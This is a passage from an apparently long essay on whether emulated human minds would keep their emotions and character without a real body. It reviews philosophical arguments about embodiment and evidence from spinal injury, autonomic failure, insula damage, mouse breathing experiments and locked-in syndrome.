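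That premise is plausible for some inputs. The body keeps blood sugar, oxygen and temperature within narrow limits, and large deviations harm the brain, so a programmer who picked values at random would nearly always make things worse. The premise is less plausible for diet or scenery, because people cope with enormous variety in both. By Dourado's own figure, 85 per cent of people in developed countries are not severely depressed, despite living very differently from their Paleolithic ancestors.

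The overlooked factors would also have to reach the brain as signals, so a simulator that got the signals right wouldn't need to model every cause behind them. Researchers are still a long way from knowing all the signals, but they would only need to find the ones that matter, which they could partly do by trial and error. The trials would be ethically troubling, as Dourado hints, because each failed emulation might be a person in distress.

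His argument therefore gives some reason to expect harm, especially in early attempts, but it leaves a great deal uncertain. It doesn't show that the harm would be insanity or that it would be permanent.

### Changed bodies and lost humanity

Dourado calls emulated minds disembodied, but Linssen and Lemmens (2016) think no working mind could be. In *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, they distinguish the body from the substrate, the physical stuff that runs the mind. In living people the two go together, because the brain sits inside the body. An emulation's substrate would be computer chips, while its body would be whatever it perceived and acted through, perhaps a robot or a figure in a virtual world. They argue that uploading would change the body rather than remove it, because the brain areas used for planning and judgment are too entangled with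 those for sensing and movement to work without a body of some sort, "human-like or otherwise".

Linssen and Lemmens are optimistic about how well people would adapt. A person who sees through a robot's camera and controls its movements soon feels present where the robot is. If somebody dangles the robot over a cliff, the person's skin responds as if their own body were in danger. Delays spoil the effect, as do mismatches between what the person sees and feels. Linssen and Lemmens leave open how well anyone could adapt to a very different body, such as a snake's or a crow's.

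But the response in the robot experiment comes from the operator's own skin, heart and glands. The experiment shows that people can quickly accept a new outer body while keeping their own internal organs, whereas an emulation would have to replace both.

The historian Michael Bess goes further in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. He argues that a person exists over time, through years of exchange between brain, body and other people, so a scan of one moment would miss most of what makes somebody who they are. He also argues that the new body would have to reproduce most of a human body's main abilities and limitations, including hormones, pain, hunger, disease and lapses of memory. The emulated mind would also need a human social life, with friends, enemies and jealousies. Without all this, he argues, the result might be conscious but would be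 "in no way" recognizably human.

He ends with a dilemma for anyone who wants to be uploaded. If the machine body copies human limitations, the person gains little except durability and backups. If it removes them, the person who wanted the improvement won't survive to enjoy it. By this argument, Hanson's ems, who never go hungry unless they choose to, would presumably not be the people they were copied from.

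The dilemma works only if there is a sharp line. Bess asks for "most" of the main features of a human body but doesn't say how many could be left out, or which. Someone who never gets ill, or who forgets very little, is still recognizably human. It seems more likely that each omission would change an emulation by some amount, and missing hormones would probably matter more than missing colds. Being recognizably human is also a different standard from being recognizably the same person, since an emulation could easily pass as human and still seem like a stranger to the original person's widow.

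Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that embodied mind theory and uploading conflict over identity. Embodied mind theory holds that having a body is part of having a mind, and he thinks it implies that a mind's individual identity depends on the details of its physical makeup. Uploading assumes that the same mind can move from one vessel to another. On the embodied view, even a perfect body simulator might fail to preserve the original individual, though it could produce somebody with exactly the same temperament and values.

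Neuroscientists also disagree about uploading, though not always about the body. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* collects the opinions of six researchers at the institute, a brain research centre at MIT. Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible. Davy Deng thinks a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate even a tiny worm, and he wants to add chemical data and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Jeffrey Brown worries that people might give up their health or agency to build a model that isn't really them. Alan Jasanoff, who has written a book on how brain, body and environment together make people who they are, asks what would give an uploaded life satisfaction or purpose.

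Caitlin Lienkaemper, who speaks most directly about the body, accepts that a detailed brain simulation could in theory be conscious, but says, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts." She is mainly saying that she values her body, as she does her connection to nature and to other people, rather than making a prediction about emotion. An emulation with her values would presumably agree, and might be unhappy about its situation even if its simulated heart worked perfectly.

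## What happens to emotion when signals from the body are cut or altered

Some injuries and illnesses remove part of what the body normally sends to the brain, which allows a rough test of James's and Cannon's theories. If James was right that fear is the feeling of a changing body, people who can no longer feel those changes should be less afraid. If Cannon was right that the feeling arises in the brain, they should be about as afraid as before, but with calmer bodies.

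The test is rough because no condition removes every signal:

| Condition | What the person loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal injury in the neck | Movement and feeling in most of the body, and the nerves that rouse it | The vagus nerve, the face, most hormones in the blood |
| Complete spinal injury near the base of the spine | Some movement and feeling in the legs and pelvis | Nearly everything above, including the nerves that speed up the heart |
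| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic reactions such as a racing heart and sweaty palms | Movement, touch and the face |
| Damage to the insula | Part of the cortex that maps the body's condition | The body itself and the nerves leading from it |

### What a broken neck leaves intact

The sympathetic nerves prepare the body for action by speeding up the heart, narrowing the blood vessels and making the palms sweat. They branch off the spinal cord at the level of the chest and just below it, so a complete cord injury in the neck separates them from the brain. The brain then can't fully prepare the body for action, and it can't receive sensation from most of the body through the cord. An injury near the base of the spine leaves these nerves connected to the brain. If emotion depends on live feedback from the body, people with higher injuries should notice a greater change in their emotions.

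The vagus nerve still works after a broken neck because it bypasses the spinal cord. *Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing* (Critchley and Garfinkel, 2015) traces the signals from pressure sensors in the large arteries to the brainstem through the vagus and the glossopharyngeal nerve, which also bypasses the cord. This is presumably how people feel their hearts pound. The vagus also carries commands from the brain, so the brain can still slow the heart. The face still moves and has feeling. Blood still carries hormones to the brain, but a neck injury weakens the rush of adrenaline in an emergency because it depends largely on nerves from the cord.

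An emulation without a body simulator would receive no bodily signals. If people with broken necks feel emotions as strongly as they did before their injuries, that is reasonable evidence that an emulation could do without some of these signals, but poor evidence that it could do without a body.

### Hohmann's interviews

The best-known evidence for James comes from a psychologist who was himself paraplegic. Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 male veterans, five with injuries at each of five levels from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from afterwards, and to compare how they had felt. Most of the men reported less fear, anger and sexual excitement, but they had become more sentimental:

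| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Couldn't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

The level of the injury mattered roughly as James would have expected. Four of the five men with neck injuries described a large drop in fear. None of the five with the lowest injuries reported any drop, and three of them were more afraid than before, mainly of falling.

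One man with a neck injury had dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he couldn't easily reach it. He knew he could have burned to death, but he hadn't felt afraid. He said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another man still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because he had learned that people would take advantage of him if he didn't, but he called it "a mental kind of anger". This second man sounds a lot like the bodiless person James imagined. He still objected to injustice, so at least that part of his values seems to have survived.

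Men with injuries in the lower back, by contrast, described fear that was probably as strong as before but faded sooner. One had a tyre blow out while he was driving fast over a mountain road. He was badly scared, but he calmed down as soon as he knew everything was all right. He said calming down would have taken two or three hours before his injury.

Some of the men also behaved differently. One had been unfaithful to both his previous wives and no longer wanted to have affairs. Weaker desire would explain this just as well as the better values his friends might have credited him with, and he also seemed to be in love for the first time.

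Hohmann's study has serious weaknesses. He and the hospital's spinal specialist already believed that high injuries weakened emotion. The men had to remember feelings from as much as 17 years earlier, and the study had no uninjured comparison group. The typical man was 36 and had been injured for 11 years, so he was comparing himself with how he was at 25, and many people become less quick-tempered between those ages anyway.

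Some of the same men had earlier taken part in a study by McKelligott, an able-bodied researcher who found few changes in emotion. They told Hohmann they had held back because they didn't want McKelligott to think them odd. That may be true, but they may also have wanted to agree with Hohmann, a fellow patient whom they knew and liked.

Men at every level of injury became more sentimental, choking up more easily at farewells and films, so the lost signals probably weren't the cause. This doesn't fit a simple rule that less feedback means less emotion. Hohmann suggested that the change came from mild depression, or from a greater awareness of tender feelings in men who had come to terms with a disability.

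### Later studies of spinal injury

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to repeat the study without its weak points. They trained interviewers in both sides of the theory and had them interview 37 patients at home. Each patient described a fright from before the injury and one from afterwards, matched for what had happened and how much was at stake. The patient then picked the statements that applied from a list. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and urges, such as feeling no control over the situation.

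Twenty-three patients could recall similar frights from before and after their injury. Their average score for thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while their bodily score stayed at 7.6. For anger, which 32 patients could compare, neither score changed significantly. People with injuries higher on the spine reported fewer bodily signs of fear, but no less fear in their thoughts. When the patients directly rated changes in five emotions, most answers were "no change" or an increase, and the pattern was similar in the 14 with neck injuries.

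Bermond and colleagues think the earlier study's instructions helped produce its result. If somebody picks a memorable fright from before an injury and merely a similar one from afterwards, the first will tend to seem stronger. They also found that patients' opinions of their own emotions could change easily. About a fifth revised theirs when the researchers explained at the end that most theories give the body a role in emotion.

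Bermond and colleagues' own design may have been biased in the other direction. The patients described the later fright in the morning and the earlier one after lunch, in a programme that exhausted some of them. Tired people may pick fewer statements, which could make the earlier fright look weaker than it was. The number of statements also isn't quite a measure of how strong a feeling is, since a person can have many worried thoughts and only a faint feeling. Bermond and colleagues argue that the men in the 1966 interviews were describing full mental fear with less bodily reaction. That fits the man who said he was afraid in his sinking boat but didn't feel "trapped panic", though it doesn't fit the man with the cigarette.

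Experiments with photographs avoid the problem of memory. In *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues (2002) showed pleasant and unpleasant pictures to 19 people with spinal injuries and 19 without. The two groups gave similar ratings for how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were, and the injured group showed no loss of emotional experience. But both groups' hearts slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones, so the patients still had a bodily response to feel, presumably through the vagus. Looking at a photograph is also very different from being in real danger, such as in a sinking boat.

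In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006) list several other studies that found no impairment, including Chwalisz and colleagues (1988). They also credit Chwalisz's team with evidence that spinal patients' feelings may depend on how strongly they perceive their remaining bodily responses.

In their own experiment on learning to expect pain, they scanned the brains of seven spinal patients and seven healthy people while showing them angry faces. One face was followed half the time by a painful shock to the upper arm, where the patients still had feeling. Both groups worked out which face could bring a shock. The healthy people's hearts slowed when they saw it, even without a shock, but only one patient's did. When the shock came, the patients' hearts slowed more than the healthy group's. The nerve to the patients' hearts was evidently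 working, but knowing that pain was likely no longer produced much of a bodily response.

The scans also showed that, while expecting a shock, the patients had weaker activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Damasio thinks the brain links choices with bodily states, and stronger activity in areas involved in pain. The study had seven patients, one of whom had an inflamed spinal cord instead of a physical injury, so this is only a hint that the brain adjusts to the loss.

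Other research suggests that spinal injury makes people's own emotions harder to identify but not weaker. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) summarizes an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues on people injured within the previous year. These patients recognized other people's expressions normally but had trouble judging their own emotions when they looked at frightening or angering scenes. They still rated their reactions as intense as healthy people rated theirs.

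In *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) object that Pistoia's team didn't record heart rate or sweating, so they couldn't link the difficulty to lost signals. Depression and nerve pain are common after spinal injury and can also affect emotion. Lucci and her co-authors suggest adding a comparison group of people with a different bodily loss, such as the removal of a breast or the prostate.

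Guadagni and colleagues tested empathy in 20 people with spinal injuries and 20 without. Both groups reported about the same concern for people in photographs and about the same arousal. The patients were worse at recognizing neutral scenes as neutral, with 8.2 correct answers out of 20 compared with 11.0. On a questionnaire, they were more likely to say that they tried to see things from other people's points of view. The researchers think the patients may make up for a weaker gut reaction by reasoning about what others feel.

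They also found that people with older injuries responded less to positive pictures, with a rank correlation of about -0.67 between time since injury and emotional response. This is potentially worrying for an emulation, but the researchers tested each person only once, and the people with older injuries may have differed in other ways. The injuries were between one month and 42 years old, and 13 of the 20 people still had some feeling or movement below the injury.

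A more recent article, *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, argues that emotional changes tend to be greater after higher and more complete spinal injuries, but notes that nobody has directly tested how much of this comes from altered bodily reactions. The evidence does at least rule out the strong claim for signals that run through the spinal cord, since people can lose most of them and still be afraid, angry and moved. Whether these people report somewhat weaker emotions depends a good deal on who asks them and how.

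### A body that no longer reacts

In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands break down, usually late in life. Patients can still walk and feel touch, but their bodies hardly react to a fright. The brain still receives signals from the beating heart, but those signals barely change with emotion. These patients are probably the closest living equivalent to an emulation whose simulated heart is fixed at a normal rate. The match isn't exact, because their blood pressure drops when they stand up.

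These patients' brains do work differently. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) compared brain scans of patients and healthy people. Activity in the dorsal pons, part of the brainstem, differed between the groups whatever task people were doing, while activity in two higher areas, the cingulate and the medial parietal cortex, differed only in some situations. Critchley and Garfinkel describe a later experiment in which threatening stimuli produced less activity in patients' insula and amygdala, which is important for fear. But a brain area can be less active without the person feeling less afraid, so the scans can't establish whether the patients' feelings changed.

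Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, studied how such patients cope with emotional and social tasks. They concluded that coping with these tasks doesn't depend critically on feeling the body's arousal as it happens. However, they found one deficit, which wasn't specific to any single emotion and which they thought needed confirming. *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli* cites the same work as evidence that autonomic failure can disrupt empathy. The patients seem to manage well, but perhaps not perfectly.

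This is less blunting than we would expect from the example of the emulated woman and the dog. Perhaps the brain learns to discount a heart that never reacts, or perhaps its estimate of the heart rate matters less to emotion than Seth and Barrett believe. Heims and colleagues didn't set out to measure this, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

Another explanation they offer is that the disease comes late, after patients have had decades of ordinary bodily reactions and have learned how to behave with other people. The patients may also have been able to imitate a bodily state within the brain, as in Damasio's "as if" loop.

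That would be encouraging for the emulation of an adult, which would start with the same decades of experience, but less so for the emulation of a small child. It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. People who fall ill at 60 rarely live with the disease for more than a few decades, but an emulation might run for centuries of subjective time. A learned imitation of a racing heart could fade over that time without a real one to refresh it.

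Parkinson's disease shows a similar split between feeling and bodily reaction. According to *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson’s Disease*, patients correctly judged how pleasant and how arousing pictures were, even though their skin responded less than usual to unpleasant ones. However, the disease also damages the brain's dopamine system, so it is weak evidence of what bodily changes alone would do.

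### Damage to the insula

The body's signals may also be normal while the insula, which receives them, is damaged. Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015), in *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, tested three men with damage to the right insula and nearby areas, along with 14 healthy men. The men saw photographs of faces that changed in ten steps from nearly neutral to fully angry, sad, disgusted or happy. Healthy men needed an average strength of 3.6 to recognize anger, while the patients needed 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5. All three patients recognized happiness about as easily as the healthy men did. The only statistically significant individual differences were one patient's difficulty recognizing sadness and another's difficulty recognizing disgust.

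Two of the patients also tried to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. One man's count was wrong by about 67 per cent and the other's by 99 per cent.

The changes in their daily lives are more striking than the test scores, and look more like changed traits than passing moods. One man became irritable and apathetic and never felt hot. Another mellowed, felt no anxiety and couldn't understand people who did. The third had four heart attacks in the four years after his operation, but he cycled through Japan alone and trained for a marathon, hardly feeling that he was taking a risk.

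These changes are hard to attribute to the insula alone, because the damage extended beyond it. Surgeons had removed parts of the frontal lobe from two of the men, and frontal damage alone can make people reckless or apathetic. Terasawa and colleagues also cite patients who felt emotion normally despite damage to the insula on both sides of the brain.

A man with a damaged insula has a fault in his brain, so his closest counterpart is an emulation whose brain is emulated badly, even if its heart is simulated well. If the insula does turn out to be responsible, the damage shows that the brain uses signals from the body in forming a person's attitude to risk, but not how an undamaged brain would cope if those signals stopped.

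### How breathing keeps a mouse frozen

Patients lose many things at once, but researchers can interfere with a single signal in an animal. In *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, Bagur, Lefort and colleagues (2021) trained mice to expect an electric shock after a certain sound. A day later, the mice froze when they heard the sound. Mice breathe irregularly while exploring, but while frozen, these mice took about four deep, regular breaths a second.

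Each breath moves air through the nose and activates the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smell. The breathing rhythm then spreads to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to control freezing. When mice froze, 45 per cent of the neurons recorded there fired in time with the rhythm, compared with 23 per cent when the mice were active.

To disrupt this route, the researchers removed all or part of the olfactory bulb from some mice and, in others, used light to activate neurons in the bulb 13 times a second, which scrambled the breathing rhythm. Both groups spent less time frozen.

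To find out why, the team treated freezing as a series of small steps. At each step a frozen mouse has some probability of staying frozen, and an active mouse has some probability of staying active. The average length of a freeze then follows from the first probability:

average number of steps in a freeze = 1 ÷ (1 − probability of staying frozen)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second an active mouse has a 10 per cent chance of freezing and a frozen mouse has a 90 per cent chance of staying frozen. On average, the mouse will freeze for 10 seconds and then move for 10 seconds, which makes three freezes a minute. If the chance of staying frozen falls to 80 per cent, the average freeze lasts only 5 seconds. The mouse is then frozen for a third of the time instead of half, but it freezes four times a minute because it spends more time active, when a new freeze can start.

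The real mice followed this pattern. After the disruption they were just as likely to start freezing, but they stopped sooner. In the light experiment the mice froze more often, but never for more than 30 seconds.

When the researchers set the light to four flashes a second, the normal rate of breathing during a freeze, it also disrupted the rhythm and reduced freezing, possibly because the flashes were out of step with the animal's own breaths. If so, a body simulator that produced breathing at a realistic rate but with the wrong timing might be no better than one that left breathing out.

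An earlier team had reached the opposite conclusion because mice froze more after a drug destroyed the smell-sensing cells in their noses. Bagur and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the drug, which also suppresses the thyroid, made the mice lose weight and become colder. Even mice that had not been trained to fear anything stayed still for long periods, so much of the extra "freezing" may just have been inactivity.

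The experiment also has limits. The researchers interfered with the brain's response to breathing, not breathing itself. Some groups contained only seven mice, and a mouse that stops freezing may still be afraid. But the result resembles what the men with lower-back injuries said about their fear. An emulated person with the same fault would be as easy to frighten as the original but would recover faster.

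### False signals and missing ones

Researchers can also give people false bodily signals. In an experiment that Critchley and Garfinkel describe, people looked at faces while receiving false feedback about their own heartbeats. When the feedback suggested excitement, neutral faces seemed more emotionally intense to them. The feedback didn't have the same effect on how they saw faces that were already emotional. People apparently looked for a reason for their excitement and attributed it to the neutral faces because those were ambiguous.

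Bermond and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 1966, in which recorded heartbeats played through a loudspeaker intensified people's feelings about as much as real arousal does. They take this as evidence that bodily feedback works through interpretation. The sound can't reproduce the signals the heart sends along the vagus nerve, so people must have been reacting to what they believed about their hearts.

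Some bodily signals change emotional reactions within a single heartbeat. The pressure sensors in the arteries fire during each beat and stop between beats. Critchley and Garfinkel report that a brief electric shock hurts less during the beat, whereas the brain processes signs of threat more strongly then. The same signal can therefore weaken one reaction and strengthen another. A simulated heart that sent the brain only an average rate would not produce this effect.

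People also differ in how much they use such signals. In another experiment, researchers flashed two images too briefly to be seen consciously and sometimes followed one of them with a shock. People who were good at detecting their own heartbeats could guess better than chance when a shock was coming. Peter Tyrer, whose work Bermond and colleagues describe, gave healthy people drugs that imitate adrenaline and found that the drugs affected only those who tended to judge their fear by their bodies. The same faulty body simulator might therefore alter one person's emulation a great deal and another's hardly at all.

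Patients with spinal injuries can have both missing and false bodily signals. They have permanently lost many signals, with small or disputed effects on emotion. But some also have attacks of autonomic dysreflexia, in which something below the injury, such as a full bladder they can't feel, suddenly raises their blood pressure. Lucci and colleagues list anxiety among the symptoms. The comparison suggests that false signals can disturb a person more than missing ones, though an attack can be life-threatening and anxiety is a reasonable response to that. Owens, Low and colleagues suggest a more general reason in *Emotional orienting during interoceptive threat in orthostatic intolerance*. They propose that a mismatch between the signals a brain predicts and those it receives may itself cause anxiety.

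The best evidence that a bodily signal can create an emotion comes from people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, who can be almost impossible to frighten with anything they see or hear. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes an experiment in which three people with this damage inhaled carbon dioxide and all had panic attacks. They saw and heard nothing frightening, so the fear must have started with the change in their bodies.

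Carbon dioxide is an unusual signal because a build-up can mean that a person is suffocating, and the brainstem detects it directly. Most bodily signals, including Marañón's adrenaline, seem to have less effect, and false heartbeats mainly changed how intense something else seemed. For most emotions, feedback probably adjusts the strength of a reaction that the brain has already begun. The mouse results show that feedback can also keep the reaction going, and the lower-back patients provide weak evidence of this in people.

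A false signal probably does more harm than a missing one if the brain treats it as urgent and can't explain it. Nobody has tested this by removing a signal from people and then giving the same people a false version of it. Which is worse also depends on the fault. A heart stuck at a calm rate would send a false signal too, but autonomic failure suggests that an adult can live with something close to this for years. A body simulator that set carbon dioxide too high could leave an emulated person in a panic from the moment the emulation started.

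## What locked-in syndrome shows about character without movement

In locked-in syndrome, the brain still receives signals from the body but can no longer control most of its movements. A person with the classic form can't speak and can only blink and move their eyes up and down. They are fully conscious and answer questions by blinking or looking up.

### What the stroke cuts

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the front of the pons, in the brainstem. Pistoia, Carolei and colleagues (2017), in *Embodied Medicine*, explain that the damage cuts the fibres that carry movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord and to the nerves of the face and throat. It also cuts the fibres that carry a copy of each command to the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The incoming pathways survive, so patients can see, hear, and feel touch, pain, the position of their limbs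 and the state of their organs. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those 25 hadn't told the clinical staff.

An emulation would be in a similar position to a locked-in patient if its simulated body sent the right signals but didn't respond to its attempts to move. This could happen by accident. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an emulation with a generic spinal cord might spend months more or less paralysed while it adjusted. Locked-in patients are much less like an emulation with no body, and their emotions are a weak test of James's theory. If their hearts still pound when they are afraid, they still have much of what James thought fear was made of, though they can't clench their teeth or run.

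Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, can lead to the same paralysis over several years, but it shows the effects of lost movement less clearly. *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us* notes that ALS often affects thinking too, and that it is hard to tell whether the disease or the paralysis is responsible. People with ALS may also sense their bodies less accurately. Moretta, Spisto and colleagues (2022), in *Alteration of interoceptive sensitivity*, asked 55 people with ALS, all of whom could still speak or write, to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.68, compared with 0.82 for 41 caregivers. The less accurate patients also tended to find it harder to describe their feelings.

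### How content the patients are

Most locked-in patients who answer surveys do not find their condition unbearable, though many healthy people imagine it would be. *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) is based on questionnaires sent to members of a French patient association. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports two surveys of members of the same association, six years apart. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) describes home visits to Polish patients with ALS, most of whom typed answers by looking at letters on a screen.

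All three teams used the same scale, on which patients rate their present life from −5 (as bad as the worst time in their lives) to +5 (as good as the best). In the French surveys, +5 meant as good as the best period before they became locked in.

| Survey | Approached | Gave usable ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 patients | 65 | 72% rated their lives at 0 or above |
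| Rousseau and colleagues | 197 patients | 30 in both 2007 and 2013 | 70% gave the same rating or a higher one in 2013 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 103 caregivers | 19 patients | 58% rated their lives above 0 |

In the first survey, the 47 patients at 0 or above had a median rating of +3, and the other 18 had a median of −4. Patients were more likely to be happy if they had been locked in for longer, weren't anxious and had recovered some speech. More than half had recovered some speech and 70 per cent had recovered some limb movement, so many were no longer completely locked in.

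In all, 58 per cent of the patients didn't want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, and 4 of the 59 who answered the question (7 per cent) wished for euthanasia, which was illegal in France. Even among the happy patients, only half wanted resuscitation. People can enjoy their lives without wanting doctors to prolong them, but these answers are a reason not to take a rating of +3 entirely at face value. In Rousseau and colleagues' 2007 survey of the same association, 67 per cent did want resuscitation, so the answers may also depend on the wording or on who replies.

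Of the 30 French patients who gave ratings in both years, 11 rated their lives higher in 2013, 10 the same and 9 lower. Eleven of the 39 who returned the second questionnaire had worsened physically, for example by developing chronic pain, but they were not clearly less content than the rest. Patients who relied on a yes-no code to communicate gave lower ratings, though the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for suicidal thoughts.

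The Polish patients mostly wanted to go on living. All 19 would again choose the treatments keeping them alive, although 12 had started on a ventilator in an emergency, seven of them without prior information about it. Two had a clinically significant wish to die sooner, and about a quarter were clinically depressed. Their caregivers, mostly their partners, thought the patients were more depressed than the patients' own answers indicated.

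These figures come only from the people who replied. If all 103 patients missing from the first survey's results were unhappy, the proportion of happy patients would fall from 72 to 28 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but the patients who left out key answers had more pain and less education, and both tend to go with lower well-being. Helpers also passed on many of the answers, and patients may not want to complain in front of someone they depend on. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) used a national register rather than relying on a patient association, but found only ten people, four of whom took part in the questionnaires and interviews.

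Most people who become locked in after a stroke don't live long enough to join such a survey. Rousseau and colleagues cite a death rate of 87 per cent within four months, whereas the typical patient in the 2011 survey had been locked in for eight years. Bruno and colleagues point out that if unhappy patients die sooner, long-term patients will look happier even if nobody has adapted. This bias could be large in the first year, but it is probably small in later years, since the six-year study recorded only two deaths.

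*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies, including these three, and similarly found that most reported levels of well-being close to the usual standard or to those of a comparison group. It also found that between 27 and 68 per cent of patients, depending on the study, had had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia.

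Many people with locked-in syndrome can be reasonably content without movement, at least if they survive the first months and have a way to communicate. This is encouraging for an emulation with a faulty body, but it isn't direct evidence about character. A man who had become colder or more timid could still rate his life as good. *Neuroscience of consciousness in the locked‐in syndrome* (Maciejewicz, 2022) describes patients' subjective experience as poorly understood and calls for research on whether they feel like the same people they were before.

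### Faces, hands and laughter

Some emotional abilities do seem to change. *Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome* (Pistoia, Conson and colleagues, 2010) reports that patients who couldn't move their faces voluntarily were worse than healthy people at recognizing negative expressions. The researchers conclude that people identify others' emotions partly by imitating their expressions. If so, an emulation with a stiff simulated face might overlook a friend's distress and seem uncaring, even if it cared as much as ever.

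But some people with paralysed faces can read expressions well. In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) gave five difficult tests to 11 people with Moebius syndrome, which usually paralyses the whole face from birth. Two of them performed normally on all five. The other nine scored below normal on at least one, but the syndrome often affects vision and perception as well, so their paralysis may not have been the cause.

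People who have never moved their faces may also have learned other ways to recognize expressions over a lifetime, as the peer reviews published with *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* suggest. An emulated adult would not have had that time to adapt. *Emotional experience and perception in the absence of facial feedback* (Keillor, Barrett and colleagues, 2002) describes a woman with paralysis on both sides of her face who could still recognize expressions. She reported normal emotions, and her reactions to emotional pictures were as strong as other people's. Although she is only one patient, her case shows that an unmoving face doesn't have to blunt emotion.

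Brain damage could therefore explain the locked-in patients' difficulty. Aho-Özhan, Keller and colleagues (2016), in *Perception of Emotional Facial Expressions in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, report a similar problem with negative emotions in ALS, which can also affect parts of the brain outside the movement system. According to Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, thinking ability varies among locked-in patients, although older descriptions treat it as intact.

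Pistoia and colleagues' 2017 paper lists other changes. Patients have trouble imagining their hands in different positions. Brain scans show an unexpected loss of cortex, including in areas that help represent the body. Some patients also have pathological laughter and crying, outbursts that are out of proportion to what they feel or don't match it at all. The evidence for this in locked-in syndrome is a report of four cases. A visitor could easily mistake the outbursts for a change in temperament, when the patient has mainly lost control over expressing emotion.

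*Cortical Brain Changes in Patients With Locked-In Syndrome Experiencing Hallucinations and Delusions* (Sarà, Cornia and colleagues, 2018) describes a review of ten patients' records that found hallucinations or delusions in five. Four had both visual hallucinations, typically of people or objects moving around the room, and false sensations of movement, typically in their own limbs. The symptoms usually began about a month after the injury, lasted about four months, and tended to ease when staff kept explaining that the perceptions weren't real. The fifth patient had delusions of jealousy, which needed antipsychotic drugs and improved with treatment. This jealousy was a symptom, though it could have been mistaken for a character trait.

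### A command without a movement

Pistoia and colleagues think these problems may come from a constant mismatch between the movement the brain predicts and the movement it senses. When a healthy woman decides to raise her hand, her motor cortex sends a command towards the muscles and a copy to the cerebellum. The cerebellum uses the copy to predict how the movement will feel, then compares the prediction with the signals that come back from the body:

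mismatch = difference between predicted movement and sensed movement

If the mismatch is small, her brain treats the movement as her own and weakens the sensation. This is a common explanation of why people can't tickle themselves. If the mismatch is large, her brain is likely to treat the sensation as coming from outside and strengthen it.

Suppose someone tries to raise her hand 30 centimetres and it rises 29. The mismatch between the intended and actual movement is 1 centimetre. If she were locked in, her hand wouldn't move, and the mismatch would be 30 centimetres every time she tried. Pistoia and colleagues suggest that this persistent mismatch weakens the brain's representation of the body and causes patients' outbursts of laughter and crying. They propose attaching vibrating devices to a motionless limb to make it feel as if it is moving.

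This explanation has a gap, because the stroke cuts the command's route to the cerebellum as well as its route to the muscles. If the copy of the command never arrives, the cerebellum should predict no movement, and a motionless hand would match that prediction. The mismatch might instead arise in the cortex, between the intention to move and the feeling of a still limb, or it might depend on fibres that survived the stroke. The 2017 paper is a short commentary and reports no measurement of the mismatch. Damage to the brainstem could also cause the laughter and crying directly, by weakening the cortex's control over the circuits that produce them.

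The theory may fit an emulation better than it fits the patients. A copy of a healthy brain would include an intact pons, so each command would produce a prediction, and the signals from a poorly fitted body would often not match it. If an emulated woman moved her hand at 30 centimetres a second and the signals came back a fifth of a second late, her hand would always seem 6 centimetres behind. If her simulated arm were 10 per cent too long, her hand would overshoot.

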